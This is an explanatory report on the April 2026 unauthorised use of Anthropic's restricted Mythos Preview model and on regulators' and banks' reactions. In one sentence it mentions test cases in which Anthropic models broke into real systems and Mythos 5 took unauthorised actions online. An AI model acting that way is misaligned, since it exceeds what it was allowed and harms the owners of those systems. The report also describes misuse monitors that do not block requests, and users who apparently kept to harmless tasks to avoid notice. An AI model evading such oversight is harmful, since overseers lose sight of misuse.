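# How regulators, lawmakers and banks reacted to the April 2026 breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview

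## The model, the breach and what Anthropic said

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a small group of outsiders had been using the model without permission.

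Before news of the breach came out, the model had alarmed financial supervisors, the public bodies that check whether banks and other financial firms operate safely. Legislators, bank executives and security specialists were worried too. Many of them spoke about the model and the breach within the same few weeks, so the order of events and the exact nature of the breach matter.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

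A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists.

One flaw that Mythos Preview found shows how a vulnerability, an exploit and a zero-day are related. OpenBSD is an operating system known for strong security, and many firewalls run on it. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer tell a sender which parts of a transmission have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing parts. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that the code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began. This omission and a second mistake together created the vulnerability.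 The exploit was a message with an invalid starting number, which would remotely crash the receiving machine. Nobody noticed the flaw for 27 years, so it was a zero-day all that time. Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's developers, who patched it.

The research group Epoch AI points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn that information into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did it much faster and without human help.

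### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic staff had spent the preceding weeks looking for zero-days with Mythos Preview, and they said they had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That total is partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had by then reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

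Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the same skill makes the model good at both repairing and attacking software. The company was most worried about exploits. A few weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build the components of an attack and join them into a complete one, and that this was among the main reasons for the limited release. Users also needed little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

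On 7 April, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found still had no patch, and anyone else with the model might have found the same ones before they were fixed. Anthropic expected other models to reach a similar level before long, and it wanted the makers of the most important software to have a head start. Carlini and colleagues thought that defenders would gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, but they warned that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies released the models carelessly.

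Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, did not require this.

Some people suspected a sales pitch. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Fortune). But there was also evidence from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from its predecessors in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

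### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic provided the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

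Press reports often give the total as 40. For instance, the Agence France-Presse story in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, refers to 40 major technology firms. That figure seems to come from the second group alone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June post that added about 150 organisations, lists the number of initial partners as roughly 50.

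Under the terms, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work. They could scan their own code and the open-source software they depended on, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that companies rely on. It also said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and did not receive a copy of it.

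Anthropic used two safeguards against misuse of the model. It vetted the organisations that it let in, and it ran automatic monitors for three kinds of activity: plainly forbidden work, such as writing a computer worm; risky but occasionally legitimate work, such as developing exploits; and routine defensive work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. In models for general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind outright and much of the second. It explained in the system card that it switched this blocking off for Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. If an outsider got past the vetting, the monitors might alert Anthropic to an attack in preparation, but they would not stop the model from answering.

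Besides the Glasswing partners, a small number of outside vendors have access to Anthropic's models, which they help develop. The breach happened in a vendor environment, a computer system through which these contractors can use the company's products. No report traces the breach to a Glasswing partner.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and kept using it regularly. They used permissions that one of them already had as a worker for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access when the story came out two weeks later, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of it.

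Nearly all of this comes from one person, whom Bloomberg did not name because the person feared reprisals. Gizmodo, in *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, identified the source as a member of the group, so the description of the group's conduct comes from the group itself. The source also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is strong evidence that this person could use the model at that moment, but much weaker evidence about how many others could, how long they had been using it, or what they had asked it for.

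The group's members said they had done nothing harmful. They used the model for tasks such as building simple websites, not for hacking, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Decoder in *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The source said they liked trying out new models and had no wish to cause damage. SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), wrote that the group had reportedly avoided offensive tasks so as not to be noticed. That would make sense, because Anthropic monitored the model for signs of cyber misuse, and a request for a simple web page would have been unlikely to trigger an alert. The group may have had both motives, but there is no public record of its requests to check its account against.

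The source also told Bloomberg that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but no one has publicly confirmed this. Bloomberg also asked whether anyone else was using Mythos Preview without permission, and for what purpose, and that question is still open. People who want to keep such access for an attack don't typically show it to a journalist, so this group's behaviour is a poor guide to what a more secretive intruder would do.

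### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments. By 22 April, SiliconANGLE reported, the company had added that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

In this carefully worded statement, Anthropic acknowledged a report, an investigation and the alleged location of the access. It did not explicitly confirm or deny that outsiders had used the model, though the live demonstration leaves little reason to doubt it. It also left out the number of users, the dates and what the users had done. Anthropic gave the assurance about its own systems a day after Bloomberg's story, when the investigation had barely begun, so "no indication" means only that nobody had found any yet. The assurance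 also covered only Anthropic's own systems, which could be untouched while outsiders used its most restricted model in a vendor's environment.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation. Claims about how long the access lasted and whether the use was harmless therefore still rest on the unnamed source. Anthropic may be able to settle at least part of this from its own monitoring of the model.

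Several other incidents are easy to confuse with the breach. Fortune had revealed the existence of Mythos in March, after Anthropic left documents about it in a publicly accessible database. That leak exposed information about the model but did not give anyone access to it. It may also explain why some websites give a launch date earlier than 7 April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August, discusses three cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Mythos 5, a later model, took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In those four cases the AI system did something nobody had authorised, whereas in the April breach unauthorised people used the model and it did what they asked.

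### Using a model and stealing its weights

Neither Bloomberg's reporting nor Anthropic's statement indicates that a copy of the model got out, although Fortune's headline says that users "leaked" it.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Ordinary users never handle the weights, but send requests to computers that hold them and receive answers. The company that runs the service can record these exchanges, watch for misuse and close an account, which ends the user's access to the model. The group in the private forum used Mythos Preview from outside, by sending requests like these.

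Someone who copied the weights could, with enough computing power, run the model on their own machines, where Anthropic could neither see what they did nor stop them. They could retrain it to remove any safeguards against helping with attacks, and pass it on to others. Anthropic could not undo this with a patch or a password change. For a government worried about a rival state or a criminal gang, theft of the weights would mean a lasting loss of control, whereas the company can in principle end unauthorised use on the day it discovers it.

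Unauthorised use can still do lasting harm, because the user keeps the model's output. An exploit that the model wrote on 8 April would keep working after Anthropic closed the account, until someone patched the flaw and the owners of the affected machines installed the update. Anthropic's own engineers had obtained such exploits overnight. The group had the model for two weeks and, according to the source, used it for simple websites throughout.

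## Which official reactions were to the breach and which to the model

Officials had been discussing Mythos Preview in public for nearly two weeks when Bloomberg reported the breach at 21:41 UTC on 21 April, late evening in London and the morning of 22 April in Sydney. By then the US Treasury Secretary had called in the heads of the biggest banks, the British government had written to business leaders, and central bankers in Washington had publicly expressed concern about the model. Some later accounts link these steps to the breach as if one had caused the other.

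A statement's date and text are enough to place it in one of three groups: statements made before Bloomberg's story, later ones that do not mention the breach, and those that cite the breach. The table sorts twelve of the best-documented cases by the day officials acted or spoke. The press found out about two of them only later.

| Date (2026) | Event | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell meet the heads of large US banks (reported 10 April) | Before the report |
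| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets the country's major lenders | Before the report |
| 12 April | Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns about the model on US television | Before the report |
| 14 April | Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank and Tobias Adrian of the IMF give warnings in Washington | Before the report |
| 15 April | Two British ministers publish an open letter to business leaders | Before the report |
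| 20 April | Two Australian supervisors say that they are monitoring the model | Before the report |
| 22 April | The Reserve Bank of Australia says that it is monitoring the model | After, no mention |
| 22 April | The British security minister addresses a cybersecurity conference (advance text) | After, no mention |
| 29 April | Canada's bank supervisor emails banks and insurers (reported 13 July) | After, no mention |
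| 30 April | Australia's bank supervisor threatens action over poor AI controls | After, no mention |
| After 21 April, day unknown | US Representative Seth Magaziner gives an interview | Cites the breach |
| 13 May | 35 members of the US House of Representatives write to the White House | Cites the breach |

### Before the breach became public

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg made the meeting public three days later in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). People familiar with the meeting said that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They summoned the chief executives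 of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could spread through the financial system.

Powell's presence mattered because the Trump administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that week an appeals court had declined to suspend the label. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell would not have been there over that dispute, and that the concern was about the financial system as a whole.

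Bessent and Powell could act so quickly because Anthropic had already talked to US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. They knew about the model in advance but could hardly have known about the breach, which according to Bloomberg began that same day.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, was asked about the meeting in a Fox News appearance on 10 April. He said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". His account gives the government a bigger part in the decision than Anthropic's does, but both are about the release of the model.

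In the same week, on 10 April, the Bank of Canada met the major banks and other financial firms to discuss the risks from Mythos. At about the same time, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), said it did not plan short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). That statement helps explain the email OSFI sent later in the month.

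These worries were aired most widely around the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington, which bring together finance ministers and central bankers. On the eve of the meetings, Georgieva gave an interview to the American broadcaster CBS, which opened with the war in the Middle East and its effect on oil and gas supplies, as CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026) shows. On Mythos, Georgieva said that "time is not our friend" and that the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. She also asked for more attention to "guardrails" for financial stability, as CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos* reports.

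Two days later Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, advised governments to "stay at the frontier" of AI threats and to be very active in their cybersecurity policies. Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported that fear of Anthropic's new models dominated conversations at the meetings. A second Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), said instead that the war dominated the talks and Mythos added "a layer of dread".

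That report also contains the remark most easily mistaken for a comment on the breach. "If it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad," Lagarde told Bloomberg Television on 14 April. If Bloomberg's later source is right, unauthorised users had already had the model for a week by then, but Lagarde was describing a possibility, and nothing in her remark suggests she knew about their access.

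C. S. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system on 17 April and expected more powerful threats to follow. But *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) also quoted Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank, who said that the model was not "setting off any alarm bells". Three people at European supervisors said in the same article that they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos through their existing procedures.

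Three official remarks about the model are reported without exact dates, so they cannot show how worried officials were before the breach became public. Computer Weekly quotes a speech at Columbia University in which Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", but dates it only to April. *Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives no day for Bailey's remark to the BBC that the development had to be taken "very seriously", or for the Canadian finance minister's description of Mythos as "the unknown unknown".

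### The British open letter

The fullest official text from before the breach was reported is *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April from Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. They wrote that the most serious attacks had until then depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. New AI models, they said, could now find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier.

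The ministers relied on tests by the government's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The ministers saw this as a problem that went beyond one company. They pointed out that OpenAI had announced the night before that it was expanding its own restricted-access programme for cyber defenders, and they expected other companies to follow.

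They wrote that the protections against AI-driven attacks were the same ones the government already recommended, and they asked businesses to do three things. The first was to have boards discuss cyber risk instead of leaving it to the IT department, and rehearse their response to a serious incident. The second was to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme covering basics such as up-to-date software, and push their suppliers towards the same standard. The third was to sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The letter contains nothing about how Anthropic guarded its model. Its premise is that attackers will get such tools one way or another, so businesses should prepare.

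The government updated the web page on 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's story, but the page still has no mention of the breach. This is only weak evidence that the ministers saw no need to revise their advice, because the update may have been purely technical.

### After the report, without mentioning the breach

The Reserve Bank of Australia said on Wednesday 22 April, the day Australians woke up to the news, that it was talking to other regulators, the government and regulated firms. According to *RBA is monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI over cyberattack fears* (Pandey, 2026), the bank and its fellow regulators would "continue to assess the implications of these technological advancements".

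The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, had already used the same phrase, as Cyber Daily reported, and the rest of the sentence, about the safety and resilience of the financial system, also matches. Shadow AI Watch (2026) dates APRA's version to 20 April. It came from a Reuters story, published by iTnews as *ASIC, APRA among regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos*, in which several regulators in the region described their response to the model. The central bank therefore seems to have reused a line that the regulators had agreed before the breach was public.

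In Britain, Jarvis spoke at CYBERUK, a government cybersecurity conference, on the same Wednesday. The UK Government announced in advance that he "will tell" the audience that AI companies should help the state to build automated cyber defences. Bloomberg's story had appeared only the night before, too late for a minister's conference speech to be arranged in response. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also wrote to operators of essential services at about this time. Its *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications* refers to the ministers' open letter as having appeared "last week", which places it in the week of 20 April, either before or after the breach report. Ofcom gives the announcement of the model and the AI Security Institute's test results as its reasons for writing.

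OSFI sent the Canadian email on 29 April, eight days after the breach report. The press described it in July simply as an email from April, so it could easily be grouped with the meetings early that month. The exact date comes from documents that Reuters obtained through an access-to-information request, in a story carried by GDN Online. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same date but relies on Reuters, so the date has only one original source.

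OSFI addressed the email to chief technology, information security and risk officers at banks and insurers. It warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that firms have less time to deal with a flaw before someone exploits it. The released copy is redacted, so the hidden text could mention the breach. On 13 July, after questions from Reuters, OSFI posted a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on its website. The bulletin is dated April 2026 and contains almost the same sentence about the compressed timeframe, so it is probably the one that the email delivered. It names Mythos Preview in its opening lines and does not mention the breach.

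OSFI warned in the bulletin that attackers could hit many institutions almost at once if those institutions still scan for flaws periodically and install patches on a fixed schedule. It suggested faster patching, up-to-date inventories of equipment, AI tools for detecting attacks, and backups tested under realistic conditions. It also acknowledged that frequent updates can cause outages. OSFI described these as measures that institutions "can consider" and tied each set to guidelines already in force. That is consistent with what it said in mid-April about not changing its rules, and there is little sign that OSFI changed its approach after the breach.

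On 30 April APRA went further and threatened action against firms that fail to control AI risks. According to Bloomberg's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026), the threat came out of a review of banks, insurers and retirement funds that APRA had carried out in late 2025, months before Mythos Preview became a public concern.

### Statements that cite the breach

The two clearest cases both come from the US Congress. One is a letter of 13 May from 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a long request about software vulnerabilities and access to AI models that gives the breach a few sentences. The members wrote that the announcement of Mythos-level systems had prompted financial regulators to act, citing the Bessent meeting and a Japanese task force reported on 24 April. They mentioned the breach separately, as evidence that restricted models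 become targets.

Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, made a more direct connection in a Bloomberg interview. This report's only source for the interview is an undated, machine-written summary, AllMind AI's *Mythos Breach Shows Need for AI Framework, Magaziner*. According to the summary, Magaziner thought Anthropic was behaving responsibly but Congress still needed to pass a federal framework for AI.

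US agencies appear to have said nothing publicly about the breach in the first days. *Anthropic Mythos Unauthorized Access* (2026), by the security company Red Sky Alliance, found no comment by late April from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical networks, or from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. It is not a strong source, since it credits the story to The Guardian and Anthropic's statement and overlooks Bloomberg. It also can't show whether agencies were asking Anthropic questions in private.

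### How the breach and the model became one story

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and presents them under short summaries. The summaries are labelled as AI-generated and carry a warning that they do not represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI*, describes "unauthorized access by hackers, raising significant concerns among regulators and financial institutions".

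The word "raising" presents two events as cause and effect. The entry then lists authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia as stepping up their oversight, but officials in all three places had started before the breach was public. The entry's web address is dated 19 April, two days before Bloomberg's story. Most likely, the monitor opened the entry for articles about regulators and the model, then added articles about the breach and generated a new summary covering both. The entry's explanation of why it counts as a hazard supports this, because that explanation discusses the model's abilities and Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but not the breach.

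Another entry, OECD's *Australian Regulators Monitor Anthropic's Mythos AI for Banking Cyber Risks* (2026), shows the record before the merger. Dated 20 April, it covers only the Australian supervisors and attributes their concern to the model. A third, OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, combines the breach with a separate matter, the US National Security Agency's use of Mythos despite the Pentagon's warnings about Anthropic.

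The monitor's entry on the Canadian email contains a worse error. According to the OECD's *Canadian Regulator Warns Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Threats and Phishing Attacks* (2026), attackers used Mythos to write deceptive emails that cost Canadian banks tens of millions of dollars. Neither the Reuters story nor OSFI's bulletin contains this claim. Anyone who relied on the entry would believe that the model had already caused large losses and that OSFI was responding to them.

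Journalists can give the impression that an official was reacting to the breach without getting a fact wrong. Pandey's article on the Reserve Bank of Australia quotes the bank's statement and reports the breach two paragraphs later, but Pandey, not the bank, made that connection. Richardson's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI models under eye from RBA and ASIC* covers the same statement without mentioning the breach.

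A BBC story of 22 April also appears to exist in two versions. In one, *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, Tidy leads with Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who thought such tools could help defenders on balance if they were secured against misuse. *Anthropic investigating claim of unauthorised access to Mythos AI tool*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, covers what appears to be a later version, with the breach in the headline and Horne's and Jarvis's remarks further down. A reader of that version could easily think both men were responding to the breach.

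Sims and colleagues added to the confusion by mistakenly writing that the British ministers had sent their open letter to Anthropic's leaders. The letter is addressed to business leaders in general, but this description makes it look like a reprimand to Anthropic.

### What the dates can show about cause

Officials who made statements before 21 April could have been reacting to the breach only if they had heard about it privately, and there is no evidence that any had. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that the company may not have known about the breach until Bloomberg's reporters contacted it.

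The date is much less helpful in showing what officials were reacting to when they spoke after the breach was reported. APRA's warning of 30 April came nine days after the breach report, but the work behind it was months old. But an official reacting to the breach might have had good reason not to mention it. The story depended largely on one unnamed person and Anthropic was still investigating, so a careful central bank would have avoided appearing to confirm it.

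The Reserve Bank of Australia's statement could have been a reaction to either the breach or the model. Its wording predates the breach report, but the decision to speak that Wednesday may not. Reporters may have called the bank because of that morning's news of the breach, or because other Australian regulators had answered the same questions two days earlier. A record of who asked the bank for comment, and when, would settle it.

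A reaction that cites the breach was not necessarily caused by it. Most of the House members' requests would make sense even if no outsider had accessed the model. Their request that the government consider how AI companies secure "third-party vendor environments" is different, because the breach happened in one.

By the same test, OSFI's bulletin does not appear to be a reaction to the breach. The bulletin discusses outside suppliers at some length, but OSFI was worried about suppliers that attackers hit, or that cannot keep their services running while they install a constant stream of patches. The closest it comes to the events of April is a line recommending controls on access to AI in "third-party environments". That line advises banks on their own use of AI, and OSFI could have written it without having heard of the breach.

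## The case for repairing defences at once, made by supervisors and cyber agencies

OSFI's bulletin and the British ministers' open letter both assume that attackers will soon have tools like Mythos Preview, whoever controls that model. From about 20 April, supervisors and cyber agencies in several other countries took a similar position and told banks to find and fix their own weaknesses now. On this view, the breach matters less than it first appears. If criminals and hostile states will have comparable models within months, banks gain only a short delay when Anthropic guards this one well, and they should use it to make repairs.

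### How soon attackers would have such tools

People who shared this assumption disagreed about the timing. In a letter of 3 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren noted Anthropic's prediction that other organisations would introduce comparable models within 18 months (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). By the date of the letter, Anthropic had also announced that it would release models of the same class to its customers in the coming weeks. The selected organisations would therefore have a head start of only a few months, although Anthropic could still add safeguards to a public version.

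Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher who founded two security companies, thought attackers already had the capability. O'Reilly told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that researchers and attackers had shown they could quickly find vulnerabilities and chain them together using public models with the right software around them. Most of the security chiefs O'Reilly briefed believed they had 12 to 18 months to prepare. O'Reilly approved of Anthropic's restrictions and objected only to people treating them as a safety net. O'Reilly has a commercial interest in urgency, and the article includes no test comparing public models with Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of public models in April.

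Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology, at scale and across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That is later than O'Reilly's date, but the NCSC was forecasting widespread attacks on essential services, not the first successful ones. Organisations can start dealing with known vulnerabilities today. A bank can take years to replace an old system, so even the latest of these dates is a reason to begin at once.

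### How one flaw can reach many banks

Banks still commonly run complex, interconnected systems that are often decades old, Reuters reported in April. Flaws can go unnoticed in old code for a very long time, as one in OpenBSD did for 27 years. Manufacturers stop issuing patches for products they no longer support, so flaws found later stay open. Because banks' systems are connected, an intruder who breaks into a neglected one may be able to move on to a more valuable one.

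Even where a patch exists, banks need time to install it. They have to find every machine running the affected software, check that the update won't break other systems, and choose a moment when a failure would do little damage. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that organisations used to talk about applying critical patches within days, and "that's coming down to minutes" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). Few banks could test an update to a payment system in minutes, so Horne's figure is better understood as a sign of how urgent the problem is than as a target.

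Coordinated disclosure, the usual way of reporting flaws, is also under strain. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and keeps quiet until a patch is ready. This works as long as nobody else finds it in the meantime, which becomes less likely when many people have a tool that searches for flaws automatically. A spokesperson for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told S&P Global (2026) that existing methods of disclosure and patching could become "structurally inadequate".

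Finally, banks buy much of their technology from the same companies. If an attacker finds a flaw in a widely used operating system or cloud service, one exploit may work against dozens of banks, and the banks cannot repair the supplier's code themselves. Without advanced AI, criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and stole data from more than two thousand organisations, many of them financial institutions, at an estimated cost of over $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused disruption with no attacker involved, which also shows the danger of rushing out patches.

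### The Federal Reserve staff study

Both examples come from *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that tried to measure the risk from shared suppliers about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Federal Reserve staff and an outside academic wrote it, and it does not represent the Fed's official view.

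The data come from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. CyberCube gives each firm a security score out of 100, based on more than 40 factors, most of them visible from outside the firm, such as unpatched software and products that are no longer supported. It also gives each firm an exposure score, which rises with the firm's size and the threats it faces. Firms with a security score below 52 and an exposure score above 64 count as high-risk.

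By this measure, 27 of the 100 largest US banks were high-risk, as were 42 of the 100 largest non-bank financial firms and about 55% of the roughly 200 shared suppliers whose failure could cause losses at many firms at once. Banks can hardly avoid some of these suppliers. Microsoft's email and cloud services, Amazon Web Services, the network company Cloudflare and DigiCert, which issues the certificates that prove a website's identity, were each connected to at least 95 of the 100 banks.

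A huge cloud company gets a high exposure score partly because of its size, so the 55% figure does not mean that more than half of these suppliers are careless. The estimated chance of an incident rises from about 2% to 10% as the ratio of exposure to security rises from 1 to 2.5, but that ratio explains only around 1% of the variation in the incident data. Chang and colleagues also could not see how well the firms managed risk internally or how quickly they could recover.

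They then ran 50,000 simulations for each of 24 kinds of attack on suppliers. The table shows the six kinds that cost the 100 banks the most, with the median loss and an extreme loss for each. The extreme loss is the 50th-worst of the 50,000 results.

| Attack | Most banks affected | Median loss ($ billion) | Extreme loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft from a leading e-commerce platform | 4 | 0.1 | 83.9 |
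| Destructive malware at a cloud provider | 90 | 0.2 | 43.5 |
| Destructive malware in a server operating system | 77 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Ransomware in a server operating system | 80 | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Ransomware in the operating system of desktop computers and other user devices | 92 | 0.2 | 27.6 |
| Ransomware at a cloud file-sharing provider | 63 | 0.2 | 16.0 |

Routine incidents at individual banks came to about $3.5 billion in an equally extreme year. Chang and colleagues say in their summary that attacks on suppliers could cost about 60 times as much. They got this figure by adding up the extreme losses from all six scenarios, so banks would lose that much only if all six disasters struck together, each close to its worst. The most expensive single scenario costs about 24 times as much as the routine incidents and affects four banks at most. Destructive malware at a cloud provider is closer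 to what supervisors feared, since it can hit 90 banks. Its extreme loss is about 13 times the routine figure.

These estimates could also be too low. The simulations leave out knock-on effects, such as market panic or losses at firms owed money by a stricken bank, and the data predate Mythos Preview. Criminal groups were behind about three-quarters of the attacks in the worst scenarios, and they have the most to gain from a model that does the work of scarce experts. The study cannot show how much more often such attacks would happen once criminals had one, but it does support the claims that a single flaw can reach most of the banking system and that a bank which secures only its own software has dealt with only part of the problem.

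Supervisors' powers over suppliers differ between countries. The Boston Fed (2025) contrasted the United States with Britain, where a 2023 law lets the government designate suppliers as critical. Financial regulators can then demand information from those suppliers, investigate them and enforce rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has its own designation system and sets requirements for reporting incidents and testing resilience.

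There is also an economic argument for compulsion, which draws on two models reviewed by Chang and colleagues. In one, banks spend too little on security because each can rely on the others' precautions. In the other, firms spend too little even if they can show clients how much they invest, but a required minimum can correct this. If these models are right, even alarming advice will not produce enough repair work on its own.

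### What officials asked for in Asia and the Pacific

Banks nevertheless got mostly advice in April. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, gave the most specific advice. It told financial institutions to "redouble efforts" on security, find and close vulnerabilities, and install patches promptly. It was also working with the national Cyber Security Agency to strengthen critical infrastructure operators, including banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears*. The agency had published a similar warning on 15 April without naming Mythos.

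South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service met security officers from financial companies in the week before 20 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Mythos Leads Global Bank Regulators to Call For Increased Vigilance*, which cites a Reuters report. The country's financial regulator also held an emergency meeting that week, and people familiar with it told Bloomberg that participants mostly exchanged what they knew because so much was uncertain. A government committee on security met too, and suggestions there included an AI defence system that responds in real time. Its chairman, Lee Won-tae, said that AI, not humans, now had the initiative in hacking. He also warned that outdated security rules would hold back South Korea's ambition to become a leader in AI.

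In Australia, the securities regulator ASIC said it expected financial firms to be "on the front foot every day" in protecting customers. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, published a more detailed post for businesses and public bodies. It cited Mythos as an example of what the most advanced models could mean for security, and recommended that organisations have strong baseline protection and use AI to search for flaws in their own systems. It also admitted that "no mitigation strategy can provide complete protection", a caveat missing from most of the other statements.

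New Zealand's central bank, like Australia's, said on 22 April that it was monitoring the release of the model and was in touch with other regulators around the world. A day later a spokesperson for Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the government was working with software providers and with Anthropic to learn about new vulnerabilities. Burke's office was therefore seeking early information from the company that was finding the flaws, which general advice on patching can't supply. The spokesperson also welcomed Project Glasswing as a way to help providers build more secure software. Reuters' account of these remarks, two days after the breach report, contains nothing about unauthorised users.

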